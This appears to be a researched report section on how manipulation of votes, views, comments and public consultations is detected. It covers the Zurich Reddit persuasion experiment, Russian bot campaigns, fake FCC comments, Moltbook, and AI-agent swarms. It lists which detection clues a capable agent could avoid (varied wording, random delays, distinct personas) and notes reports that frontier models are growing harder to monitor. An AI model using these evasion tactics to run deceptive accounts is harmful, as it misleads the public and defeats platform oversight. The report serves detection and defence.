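The most successful participants said the artificial comments were too formal, polite and agreeable, and lacked sarcasm and personal stories. Better prompting could easily remove these cues. The researchers had given the models only a minimal instruction to behave like Reddit users, and earlier tests found that models became much more convincing when told to adopt a particular human character. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, people labelled the output of nine of 13 models as human at least half the time.

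Being able to ask questions in a live conversation may not help people much in spotting automated accounts. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 17 people and 19 language models chatted in groups of four for three minutes at a time, then named the humans in their group. Participants sometimes mistook models for humans, even though their task was to tell them apart. The paper also describes a much larger online game, *Human or Not?*, in which more than 1.5 million people held anonymous two-minute chats. Players judged their partners correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a bot.

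People may be better at telling humans from machines when they know one another. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) studied middle-school students playing a game in which AI "doppelgängers" impersonated them and their classmates. The students became more accurate with repeated exposure, and they used social cues and the physical limits of a machine as well as language. Classmates share knowledge that a model may lack, while strangers on a forum have little to compare a comment with.

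Software can still find differences that readers miss. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication*, tested nine models on three social media platforms and found that even the best-calibrated ones produced text distinguishable from human writing.

People may follow an automated majority even when they suspect it is automated, just as noticing that a list of search results was biased did not protect people from it. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which random pairs described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds, and each group gradually settled on shared wording. People at first resisted the wording of partners they took to be AI, but adopted it as it became the group's norm. In groups where a third of the members were AI agents,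 the agents contributed 61% of the final vocabulary. Agreeing on a description matters less to most people than voting, so they might resist longer in a real dispute.

### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

Participants in nearly all these tests knew to look for machines, but members of r/changemyview did not. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

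Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran accounts on Reddit to test how persuasive language models were. They later disclosed 34 accounts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed a public archive of 1,532 comments.

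For each post, the system generated 16 replies, had a language model choose the best, and published it after a random delay. Some replies used another model's guesses about the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the person's earlier posts. Others came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The researchers said they reviewed every comment for harm, so the accounts were not fully automated.

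This design weakened most of the cues people rely on. The random delay disguised the timing, and training on successful comments brought the language closer to the forum's own. The accounts also told the kind of personal stories that Bouleimen's participants had found missing. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the accounts claimed an identity in 43% of comments and appealed to personal experience in 65%. The accounts' personas included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

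In a draft of their results, the researchers wrote that no user had raised concerns that AI might have produced the comments. Some users may have kept their suspicions to themselves, because the forum's rules discourage members from accusing one another. When the moderators later announced the experiment in a post titled *Meta*, they had to explain that members could discuss the fake accounts there without breaking Rule 3. They did not describe any earlier suspicions of their own.

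The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to tell them on 17 March 2025, as the study's ethics approval required. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its reply, and informed the forum's members on 26 April.

Reddit noticed more of the accounts than its users did. It removed 21 of the 34 (62%), and its chief legal officer said the company had been able "to detect many of these fake accounts". Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, say the order of events is unclear and ask whether Reddit acted only after the moderators complained. The moderators' description of events suggests that it acted earlier. The researchers gave them separate lists of active accounts and accounts that Reddit had already removed, and when the moderators published the 13 active names, they had not yet asked Reddit to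 remove any.

Reddit has not explained how it detected the 21 accounts or how many comments each had posted by then. The removals did not alert the moderators, so people who had argued with these accounts or awarded them deltas did not learn that they were fake until the announcement.

The moderators objected that members had not consented and that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the ethics commission again. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, calling the risks minimal. After Reddit threatened legal action, the university said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers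 Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

### When real people come under suspicion

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots. In the comments below the article, one reader vouched for the members of a close-knit video game forum on Reddit, many of whom the reader knew well. Another replied that about 95% of Reddit was bots and advised checking those people again.

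Social media users commonly accuse one another of being bots. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, collected about nine million English-language Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 that made this accusation. Until 2016, the words most closely associated with "bot" included "software" and "script", and users often accused accounts that repeated themselves. From 2017, the associated words included "troll", "idiot" and "moron", and the accusations increasingly arose in arguments about elections, vaccines and other political subjects.

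Assenmacher and colleagues took 13,638 accounts that at least two people had accused directly and compared the accusations with scores from Botometer, a program that estimates how likely an account is to be automated. Before 2017, accounts with more accusers tended to have somewhat higher scores (a correlation of 0.23). Afterwards the relationship almost disappeared (0.08), and the number of accusers became nearly useless as evidence of automation. Botometer makes mistakes too, so its scores cannot prove that any particular accusation was false.

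On DartPost, by contrast, accounts with several reports were much more likely to be bots. Participants reported accounts privately and could earn money for correct reports. On Twitter, people could make accusations without penalty and use them as insults.

Most of the political accusations that Assenmacher and colleagues examined came from left-leaning Americans and targeted right-leaning ones. That alone does not show bias, since there may have been more bots on the right. Experiments are better evidence because researchers know which accounts are automated. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots*, tested 656 people and found that Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for humans, while Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative humans for bots.

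*Not our kind of crowd!* (2025) also found that partisanship explained systematic errors in an experiment with 619 people. In a separate survey, users tended to associate the dangers of bots with their political opponents. Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz similarly report that people more readily attribute a message to a bot when it contradicts their ideology. However, an earlier experiment described by Assenmacher and colleagues found this effect only among more experienced Twitter users.

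This bias would make suspicion an unreliable sign that a tally is false. If an automated agent added votes for one party's position, that party's supporters would be the least likely to question the accounts behind them. Its opponents might well complain, but some of them would also have blamed bots if they had lost fairly.

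## How manipulation of real platforms came to light

Operators, researchers and journalists, rather than ordinary readers, usually discovered the best-documented cases of manipulation on real platforms. They saw comments arriving seconds apart or accounts that posted once and went quiet, or they heard from people who denied writing messages that carried their names. Suspicious totals rarely alerted them.

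### Digg and Reddit

Digg is a site where members' votes decide which links other people see. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back in 2025 with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit. They opened a new version to the public in January 2026 and closed it in March.

Digg's operators noticed the spammers almost at once. In a closing letter quoted by 9to5Mac, the chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that the team saw posts in which spammers pointed out that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. Pushing a link up the site might therefore raise it in Google's results too. Within hours, more automated accounts were arriving than the team had expected.

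Engadget's *Digg shuts down for a 'hard reset'* reports that Digg banned thousands of accounts and tried both its own tools and outside ones, but this was not enough. The team knew that many votes were false but could not identify them reliably enough to trust the rest. The number of banned accounts also does not show how far the rankings were wrong, since some accounts may have voted far more often than others.

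Bots may not be the only reason Digg closed. The Daily Dot quotes the company as saying it had not found "the right product-market fit", meaning that too few people wanted what it offered. Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* also mentions a struggle to gain traction. The two problems make each other worse, because a site with few real voters has few real votes to dilute the false ones.

Reddit has many more voters and claims much more success. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote on 16 June 2026 that the site revokes nearly two million inauthentic votes a day, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Reddit had about 121 million daily users at the start of the year, so that is roughly one revoked vote a day for every 60 users.

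That number doesn't show much about how accurate Reddit's scores are. Two million votes would be 4% of the total if users cast 50 million a day, but 0.4% if they cast 500 million. The number also doesn't show how many false votes Reddit missed, or how many genuine votes it revoked by mistake. How quickly Reddit revokes a false vote matters too, because any real votes the false one attracts will stay in the total.

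Reddit gave more figures in July. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) reports that automated systems caught 25,000 "spammy posts and comments" a day in the first quarter. The company said it was catching more because its tools had improved, and that spam had not meaningfully increased. Outsiders cannot check this, because the count would also rise if spam increased and the tools stayed the same. Reddit also said users were seeing 20% less spam. The Star says the drop was from the same period a year earlier, while Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* says it was from the previous three months.

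Reddit's volunteer moderators have less evidence of manipulation than its staff, and a new privacy setting has reduced it further. PPC Land reported in August 2025 that bot farms were using the setting to hide their accounts' posting history, which moderators had relied on to spot coordinated accounts by hand. Reddit's own systems can still access that history.

Two older tests show what got past Reddit's defences, because the testers knew which votes or accounts were fake. In 2016 the journalist Jay McGregor bought votes for invented stories and got them onto the front page for under $200. The public found out because he published what he had done. In another test, moderators identified 20 of 50 fake accounts. The testers had a complete list, so they knew the moderators had missed the other 30. Nobody can tell from the votes Reddit revokes today how many manipulated votes it misses.

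### View counts on X

A view count is an especially weak collective signal because viewing a post requires no decision. Yet people treat a large count as a sign that the post matters.

On 16 October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of false posts on X before the US midterm elections. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes the report. Some posts carried AI-made clips of actors and musicians, including Robert De Niro and Cher, attacking Democrats, and others accused individual candidates of corruption. The first clips had appeared in early September, about six weeks before the report.

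Specialists had recognised the campaign much sooner. Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, gave journalists 16 of the videos, and The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) described them on 14 September. At least eight of the posts had gone up on 11 and 12 September. The project linked the accounts to Matryoshka, a Russian operation that posts fake news reports under the logos of real news outlets.

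The same operation had targeted Sweden's election a month earlier, and more is known about how people traced the false views there. Matryoshka posted six videos on 18 August, and Antibot4Navalny and Sweden's public broadcaster reported on them the next day. Nazari and Smirnova found in *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X* that individual posts had 133,000 to 211,000 views and 263 to 397 reposts. They concluded that fake accounts had probably produced much of this apparent audience.

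The evidence came mainly from the accounts. One set posted the videos, and a second set liked, reposted and viewed them. Many of the accounts published or promoted a single item and then went dormant, and their profile pictures and descriptions followed a recognisable pattern. A reader who saw only a post and its view count would have seen none of this.

Readers can sometimes detect the manipulation by comparing the totals with one another. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, analysed the same operation and found TikTok videos with ten times as many likes as views, according to the Odessa Journal. People normally watch a video before they like it, and few like it more than once, so whoever bought the likes probably forgot to buy enough views.

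*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) found that €10 would buy 156,000 false views on X in late 2025. At that price, the views on one of the Swedish posts would have cost between about €9 and €14. Nobody has shown that Matryoshka bought its views from such a seller, but the price suggests that a six-figure view count is weak evidence of a real audience.

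Few real people seem to have seen Matryoshka's posts. Max Bernhard's *Einflussnahme auf Landtagswahlen* (2026), an investigation for the German newsroom Correctiv, found that its posts about German state elections reached hardly anyone, although X's figures put their audience in the tens of thousands and some politicians and media reports repeated this. Many of the supposedly German news reports were in English, and some of the posts were in Spanish or Japanese. ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), which calls Matryoshka "Operation Overload", had reached a similar judgement.

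Experts and Germany's interior ministry told Correctiv that Matryoshka's operators want journalists and politicians to mention their fakes, which gives the fakes an audience they would not otherwise have. The operators also email fact-checkers and ask them to check the operation's own videos. A journalist who reports that a false video has 200,000 views may bring it its first real viewers, and helps the operation further by not saying that most of those views are fake.

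X also did not remove the Swedish posts quickly after people noticed them. Nazari and Smirnova's organisations reported the posts to X on 22 August as illegal impersonation of news organisations. X declined on 23 August, saying the posts did not qualify for removal as "scams and fraud", but took them down on 24 August. By then the posts had been up for six days and had already peaked.

People can also notice false counts that make them look more popular. In September 2026, several independent Russian news outlets, including Meduza, saw sudden jumps in subscribers to their channels on Telegram, a messaging app. Meduza's *Russian Telegram channels are suddenly gaining thousands of suspicious new followers* (2026) describes this as an apparent bot attack by an unknown party. Because owners know how fast their channels usually grow, they can spot such a jump more easily than new readers, who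 see only a large number of subscribers.

### Four accounts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. Screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness soon spread around the world. The site's membership figure was the first of its signals to be discredited. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but researchers at the security company Wiz found its database unprotected and saw that about 17,000 human accounts controlled them all, roughly 88 agents per account.

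Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, later examined who wrote the comments. Four accounts had written 131,399 of the 405,707 comments (32.4%), and they posted nearly all of theirs on 5 February. The busiest account left about 46,000 comments, or one every two seconds if it ran all day.

On most sites, that speed would be enough to show that an account was automated. But every account on Moltbook is supposed to be automated, so Li had to show that these four were working together. Li found 877 posts on which at least two of the four had commented. The median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and about three-quarters of the gaps were under a minute. The four typically commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters, and almost always chose posts with fewer than ten upvotes.

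Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts. The timing is good evidence of coordination but weaker evidence of a single operator, because four separate scripts reading the same list of new posts could reach a post at about the same time. Li's own analysis of the text is evidence against a single operator. The four accounts' comments were more varied than those of other users, and comments from different accounts were no more alike than comments from the same account. Li suggests that there may have been several operators, or one who deliberately varied the agents' instructions.

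These accounts altered the number of comments and how lively discussions looked, but Li did not show that they cast false votes. The study is dated 12 February, a week after the flood. Moltbook may have noticed sooner, because Li's summary attributes the collapse in the accounts' activity to "platform intervention". Elsewhere in the paper, Li writes only that they stopped.

The timing could expose the accounts because Moltbook recorded a time and an author for most comments. The author field was blank for about 39% of the comments Li collected, so nobody could test those in the same way.

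### False comments to regulators

US government agencies must invite public comments before they change many rules. Officials are supposed to weigh the arguments and do not have to follow the majority, but campaigners and politicians often cite the comment totals as evidence of what the public wants.

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The agency received more than 22 million comments. Four years later, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million were fake.

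Journalists had become suspicious within days. In May 2017, the technology site ZDNet noticed that more than 100,000 comments contained the same paragraph. The repeated text did not prove the comments were fake, because genuine campaigns often give supporters a letter to sign. Only the people named on the comments could confirm whether they had signed, and when ZDNet's reporters called some of them, they said they had not written to the FCC.

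The arrival times were ambiguous in the same way. The Pew Research Center found that on nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second. However, the FCC accepted bulk uploads, so a campaign group could have submitted many genuine comments at once.

James's investigators could legally demand company records, and these showed that broadband industry groups had paid for a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the false comments. Marketing firms were supposed to recruit real people for it, but most used names and addresses they already held. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student sent more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under software-generated names.

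Comments submitted under stolen names were easier to expose than those under invented ones, because the real people could deny writing them. To expose an invented person, an investigator would have to notice that the address did not exist or that no such person lived there.

When the FCC voted to repeal net neutrality rules in December 2017, the public knew that many comments submitted to the agency were false, but not how many or who was behind them. Those details came out too late to affect the decision.

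Language models can word each comment differently, which removes one of these clues. In 2019, Harvard student Max Weiss used an early model to write 1,001 comments about changes to Idaho's Medicaid health insurance programme, and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half the comments the government received on the proposal. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and asked it to disregard the comments. When he asked people to tell such comments from human ones, they did no better than guessing.

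More recently, the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 emails opposing a plan to curb sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times reported that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted advocacy software. The regulator's staff asked a small number of the apparent senders whether they had written, and at least three said they had not. The board had rejected the plan in 2025.

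Three denials show that something went wrong, but not how many of the 20,000 emails were false. Proof that AI wrote every email would not settle the question either. If a resident who opposes the plan asks software to draft a letter, then reads it and sends it, the letter represents a real person's view. The regulator needs to know whether each person agreed to send the message, and the text cannot reveal that.

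### Stars on GitHub and votes on AI models

On GitHub, a site where programmers share software, users can give a project a star. Others take a high star count as a sign that the software is useful and safe.

Hao He and colleagues searched several years of GitHub's public records and found about six million stars that they suspected were fake. The main clue was groups of accounts that had starred the same projects within a short time of each other. Other suspect accounts had done almost nothing except star a project. Many of the promoted projects were malware or scams, so a developer who trusted the star count could have installed something harmful.

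By the time the researchers checked, about nine-tenths of the suspect projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with a little over half of the suspect accounts. GitHub had probably found many of the projects itself, but it may have removed them for containing malware without examining their stars. The researchers had no list of known fakes for most of the period. Engineers at the software company Dagster had dealt with that problem in 2023 by buying stars to get some known fakes.

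Votes also decide the order of AI models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. In 2025, two groups of researchers estimated that between a few hundred and about a thousand false votes could noticeably change a model's position. Their results came largely from simulations and are evidence that the ranking was vulnerable, not that anyone had rigged it.

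### What the known cases leave out

Somebody found all of these cases, so they are useful for learning which traces expose manipulation, but they cannot show how much goes undetected.

Known cases may also give a misleading picture of who manipulates platforms. A campaign whose accounts all comment within 12 seconds of each other is more likely to be discovered than one whose accounts space out their comments. Suppose half of 100 campaigns are careless and half are careful, and that investigators find 80% of the careless ones but only 10% of the careful ones. They will know of 40 careless campaigns and five careful ones, so nearly nine in ten known campaigns will be careless, although the true share is half.

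Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the manipulation themselves, as McGregor and Weiss did. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, who work for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, do so every year or two. Between September and November 2025, they bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for 126 of their own non-political posts on seven platforms. About 30,000 fake accounts supplied these, and the researchers then checked what each platform removed.

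| Platform | False accounts removed after five weeks | False engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |

On average, the platforms removed half of the false accounts, up from 13% in the previous year's test. But most of the false engagement survived for a month on five of the seven platforms, and more than half did on YouTube.

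Removing fake accounts did not always correct the total. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all the accounts, but most of the engagement they had delivered remained. This made the false counts harder to investigate, because fewer suspicious accounts were left to examine.

Reporting false accounts usually did not get them removed. Five weeks after the purchase, the researchers reported a sample of the accounts. No platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days, and X removed only 2.5%. These accounts may have been unusually hard to recognise, since the platforms' own checks had probably already caught the obvious ones.

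Bluesky's result is surprising because Nazari and Smirnova praise it for removing Matryoshka's posts before they gain an audience. The findings probably differ because researchers had alerted Bluesky to Matryoshka and its habits, but nobody had pointed out the accounts that supplied the bought engagement.

This test measured only whether platforms removed false accounts, and a platform may notice one but leave it in place to watch what it does. The researchers also bought cheap services that anyone can find, while a government or company with more money might use accounts that last longer.

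Outsiders are losing some of the data they would need to detect manipulation better. In *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, DiResta (2026) examines a claim that Ukrainian strikes on the Russian technology company Yandex had silenced Russian bots. She finds that the evidence does not support the claim, and that shrinking access to platform data makes such claims harder to check. Researchers may see fewer bots because the bots have stopped or because they can no longer get the data that would reveal them.

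### Why operators report manipulation or stay silent

Reddit earned $625 million from advertising in the first quarter of 2026 by offering advertisers a place where real people give honest opinions. It therefore has a commercial reason to announce that it revokes two million false votes a day, and to avoid announcing how many it misses.

The OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) describes marketing agencies flooding r/biohackers, a health forum, with promotional and fake posts so that chatbots would repeat them. Reddit needs to reassure both its readers and the AI companies that draw on its forums.

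Other operators have less to gain from openness, because false views and followers make a platform look busier and removing them can annoy customers whose numbers fall. An operator that publishes little may still be removing a lot of false engagement. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that X published no new enforcement figures during their test, although it removed more false engagement than any other platform.

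TikTok was the only company that answered the researchers' questions about the test. It removed the false engagement only from the posts they showed it. An operator that responds well to individual complaints can give a researcher or journalist the impression that it has solved the problem when it has only fixed the cases they reported.

Public bodies can also be reluctant to admit manipulation, since admitting that a consultation is full of fake comments gives opponents a reason to challenge the decision. In November 2017, while the FCC was preparing to vote, New York Attorney General Eric Schneiderman complained that it had ignored repeated requests for records about the false comments.

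Digg's operators spoke openly about the manipulation only when they were closing the site and no longer had users to lose. If operators usually remove false accounts quietly, as Reddit did during the Zurich experiment, many people will have relied on a false signal that someone else had already detected.

| Case | Signal altered | Who noticed first | Time taken | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
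| Digg, 2026 | Votes and comments | Operator | Hours | Spammers' posts about the value of its links |
| Reddit's daily removals, 2026 | Votes | Operator | Not disclosed | Sign-up data and patterns of coordination, described only in general terms |
| Reddit's front page, 2016 | Votes | Nobody before the buyer disclosed it | Not applicable | The journalist's own account |
| X, Swedish election, 2026 | View counts | Bot researchers and a public broadcaster | One day for the videos | Accounts that promoted one item and went dormant |
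| X, US midterms, 2026 | View counts | Bot researchers, then Bloomberg | Days for the accounts, about six weeks for the views | Links to a known network |
| Telegram channels, 2026 | Subscriber counts | Channel owners | Not stated | A sudden jump |
| Moltbook membership, 2026 | Number of agents | Security researchers | Days | An unprotected database |
| Moltbook comments, 2026 | Volume of discussion | An academic researcher, or possibly the operator | A week or less | Comments seconds apart |
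| FCC consultation, 2017 | Number of comments on each side | Journalists | Days for the first signs, four years for the full account | Repeated text and denials by the people named |
| Los Angeles air regulator, 2025 | Number of objections | Agency staff | Not clear | Denials by the people named |
| GitHub | Star counts | Outside researchers | Up to several years | Groups of accounts starring the same projects together |

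## What changes when the agent is a capable AI

Most of the automated agents described so far were simple. The programs that voted on Reddit followed a fixed rule, and the Matryoshka accounts promoted one item and then became inactive. A capable AI agent is built on a large language model and can plan, remember what it has done, and change its approach when something fails. It could alter a collective signal from outside by running many accounts that look like separate people. An operator could also give it a job inside the process, such as summarising opinions, moderating, ranking posts or writing notes for people to rate.

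### Clues that a capable agent need not leave

| What exposed earlier manipulation | Example | Would a capable agent have to leave it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated text | One paragraph in more than 100,000 comments to the FCC | No |
| Regular timing | Moltbook comments seconds apart | No |
| Thin account histories | Matryoshka accounts that promoted one item | No, but histories take time to build |
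| Careless mistakes | TikTok videos with ten times as many likes as views | Less often |
| A sudden jump | Telegram channels gaining thousands of subscribers | Only if it needs a large change quickly |
| A changed result | 30 added votes in a tied poll | Yes |
| Common control | One student behind 7.7 million FCC comments | Yes, though it may be hard to see |
| Accounts and money | Company records of the broadband groups' campaign | Yes |

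Researchers have shown that software can avoid some of these clues, as Max Weiss did with varied wording and the Zurich team did with random delays. But nobody has measured how well an agent can avoid all of them at once while changing a count.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues explain in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026) that platforms' detectors usually look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. That similarity largely disappears if each account has its own slang, photographs and posting rhythm. The article is a policy argument by 22 researchers and does not report an experiment, so it gives no detection rate for such accounts.

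The signs in the last three rows of the table are harder to avoid. If an agent changes the result, anyone with a reference record can discover the change. The agent also has to steer its accounts towards the same goal, so their votes will agree more often than independent votes would. But genuine campaigners also vote together, and Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements.

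Long and Huang offer some evidence that financial records can show signs of automation when text does not. They sorted 50,895 Pump.fun accounts into four groups by how fast the accounts launched tokens and how they described them. Tokens with descriptions full of stock promotional phrases attracted more replies, which buyers can see, but their ownership was not more widely spread. Ownership was most widely spread for tokens from the accounts that looked least mass-produced. Part of that difference may come from the method, because the researchers treated tokens that no investor held as having the most concentrated ownership possible.

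Signs of AI will also become less useful as evidence of cheating. Schroeder and colleagues point out that a personal AI could help someone with little time or weak language skills take part in public debate. If many honest people use such software, an investigator who proves that an AI cast a vote will still need to find out whether an eligible person wanted it cast.

### Many accounts under one direction

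Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses as they happen, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. Older botnets instead repeat scripts that people have written and scheduled.

Swarms of AI agents could make a view look widely shared by posting it in many communities and "liking" one another's posts. The article presents this as a projection and calls its statements about harm "conditional claims", since the harms depend partly on whether platforms reward coordinated activity.

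In at least one documented case, a language model directed engagement as well as writing text. In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a commercial influence service had used its Claude model to decide when about 100 fake personas on Facebook and X should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic did not measure whether the real users noticed anything.

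Anthropic could see this operation because the service sent its instructions through Anthropic's model. A company that supplies a model can notice manipulation that a social media platform misses, because it sees the plan as well as the result. This protection disappears when an attacker downloads a model and runs it privately. Schroeder and colleagues note that open releases have made capable models easier to obtain.

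Evidence about much larger swarms comes from simulation. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated whole influence campaigns with up to 100,000 agents. The simulation records who saw each message, information that researchers can seldom get from a real platform. It can show which campaign designs reach the most simulated users, but not how many real users would become suspicious.

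In another simulation, *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026), AI agents voted on one another's posts. Messages from many sources had no reliable advantage over messages from a single source when both got equal exposure. If people behaved the same way, a swarm's main advantage would be its reach rather than the impression that many people agree. But the paper limits its findings to AI agents, and the number of others who hold a view may influence people more than it influences language models.

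A crowd of AI agents can also weaken a signal without anyone coordinating them. The average of many judgements is accurate only if people's errors are fairly independent, because independent errors tend to cancel out. If every pair of votes has a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* votes carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If 1,000 votes have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as ten independent votes. Agents that run on the same model may well produce correlated votes. In the shape-description game run by Chen and colleagues, the AI agents' descriptions were much more alike than people's before any interaction. The study did not measure votes, so the size of the correlation in a real poll is unknown. A detector that searches for similar behaviour might also flag these agents as coordinated, even if each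 had a different, honest owner.

### AI inside the process

An AI that works for the operator can influence the result without fake accounts, by choosing what people get to vote on or how they learn what others think.

Community Notes on X shows how large this role can become. Since September 2025, X has let software propose notes for human raters to judge. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes X's own software, the Community Writer, which in June 2026 proposed 41% of all notes and wrote 52% of those that raters approved for display.

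In *Briefing*, DiResta (2026) and two journalists at the news site Indicator found that the software's share had grown slightly by September. Six accounts run by X wrote more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all approved ones.

Outsiders already knew that machines were writing many of the notes. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* follows the share written by AI, and an earlier Indicator article had reported that eight bots were writing half of X's notes. Raters also saw a label on notes that came from AI. But the public data didn't show who ran the bots, and it became clear that X ran most of them only when its engineers published their paper and code.

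Miller and colleagues say the Community Writer works under the same limits as any outside AI writer, and that human raters still have the final say. DiResta accepts that raters still filter the notes but argues that X has other advantages. X can use its own Grok model and search its own posts for free, while an outsider has to pay for both. In June the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts, submitted about 40,000 and had about 3,600 approved. Few volunteers could afford to produce so many drafts to get so few approved.

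The raters' authority is also limited because they cannot approve a note that nobody proposed. The Community Writer predicts which posts are likely to get an approved note, drafts notes for them, rejects most of its own drafts, and deletes submitted notes that early raters dislike. Users influence the choice of posts by requesting notes, but a skewed choice could still change what X's readers see, and checking for false votes would not reveal it because every rating could be genuine and counted correctly.

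Of the posts with an approved note, 42% had no note from a human writer. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. People might also have given up because the software was faster, or never have considered writing a note. Miller and colleagues do not test these explanations. Approved notes rose by 86% after AI writers joined, which suggests that the software added many notes rather than simply replacing human ones.

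AI summaries raise a similar problem, because a reader cannot see what a summary has left out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarizing public opinions. A separate program rated how well each summary represented each person's opinion, on a scale from zero to one. Ratings were lower for people who thought most Americans disagreed with them than for everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. The gap between randomly chosen groups was only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The rating program agreed only moderately with human judges (a correlation of about 0.48), so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

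The researchers did not test whether people noticed the gap, but one of their results suggests that many would not. They also used software to find opinions that were actually unusual. The people who held these opinions and the people who felt they were in a minority overlapped by less than 10%. People who do not know their view is rare have no particular reason to check whether a summary has dropped it, and those who already feel alone may take its absence as confirmation that they are.

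*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that partisan bias in AI summaries of debates came mainly from leaving speakers out rather than misrepresenting them. A politician can check whether a summary includes her speech, and anyone can compare the summary with the transcript. If a public consultation has no published transcript, only participants can tell that something is missing, and each can check only for their own opinion.

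The bias can also favour the minority. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that reads people's opinions and drafts a statement the whole group might accept. Its first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them. After participants criticised the drafts, the revised statements tended to give the minority too much weight, yet participants approved of them more. A disproportionate compromise may still deserve approval, but approval is poor evidence that a statement reflects how many people held each view.

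Operators may also struggle to supervise the agents they use. The UK AI Security Institute found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee ("How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor", December 2026).

### Who gave the instruction

An investigator who proves that an AI agent added votes to a poll may still be unable to tell whether its owner ordered it to do so or the agent chose this as a way to complete a broader task. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) calls this the agent attribution problem.

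Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that for any post an agent wrote by itself, its owner could instead have privately told it to write on that subject, in that style, at about that time. The text, timing, votes and replies would look the same in both cases, so an outsider who sees only these cannot tell which happened. They present this as a conjecture, supported by this argument rather than a formal proof. The same reasoning applies to votes, which give an outsider even less information than posts.

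By this argument, an observer can't be certain which explanation is right, but may still have good reason to think one more likely. For example, Zerhoudi and colleagues count it as partial evidence that an agent acted by itself if it responds to a news event faster than a person could have written and sent an instruction. A slow response isn't evidence for either explanation, and even a fast one is weak evidence, because the owner could have written a standing instruction weeks earlier, such as to support a certain candidate whenever she appears in the news.

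According to Long and Huang, Li's study of Moltbook treated evenly spaced posts as a sign of scheduled operation and irregular ones as a sign of human prompting. This may work when owners have no reason to disguise their agents, but an owner who knows about the test can tell the agent to post irregularly.

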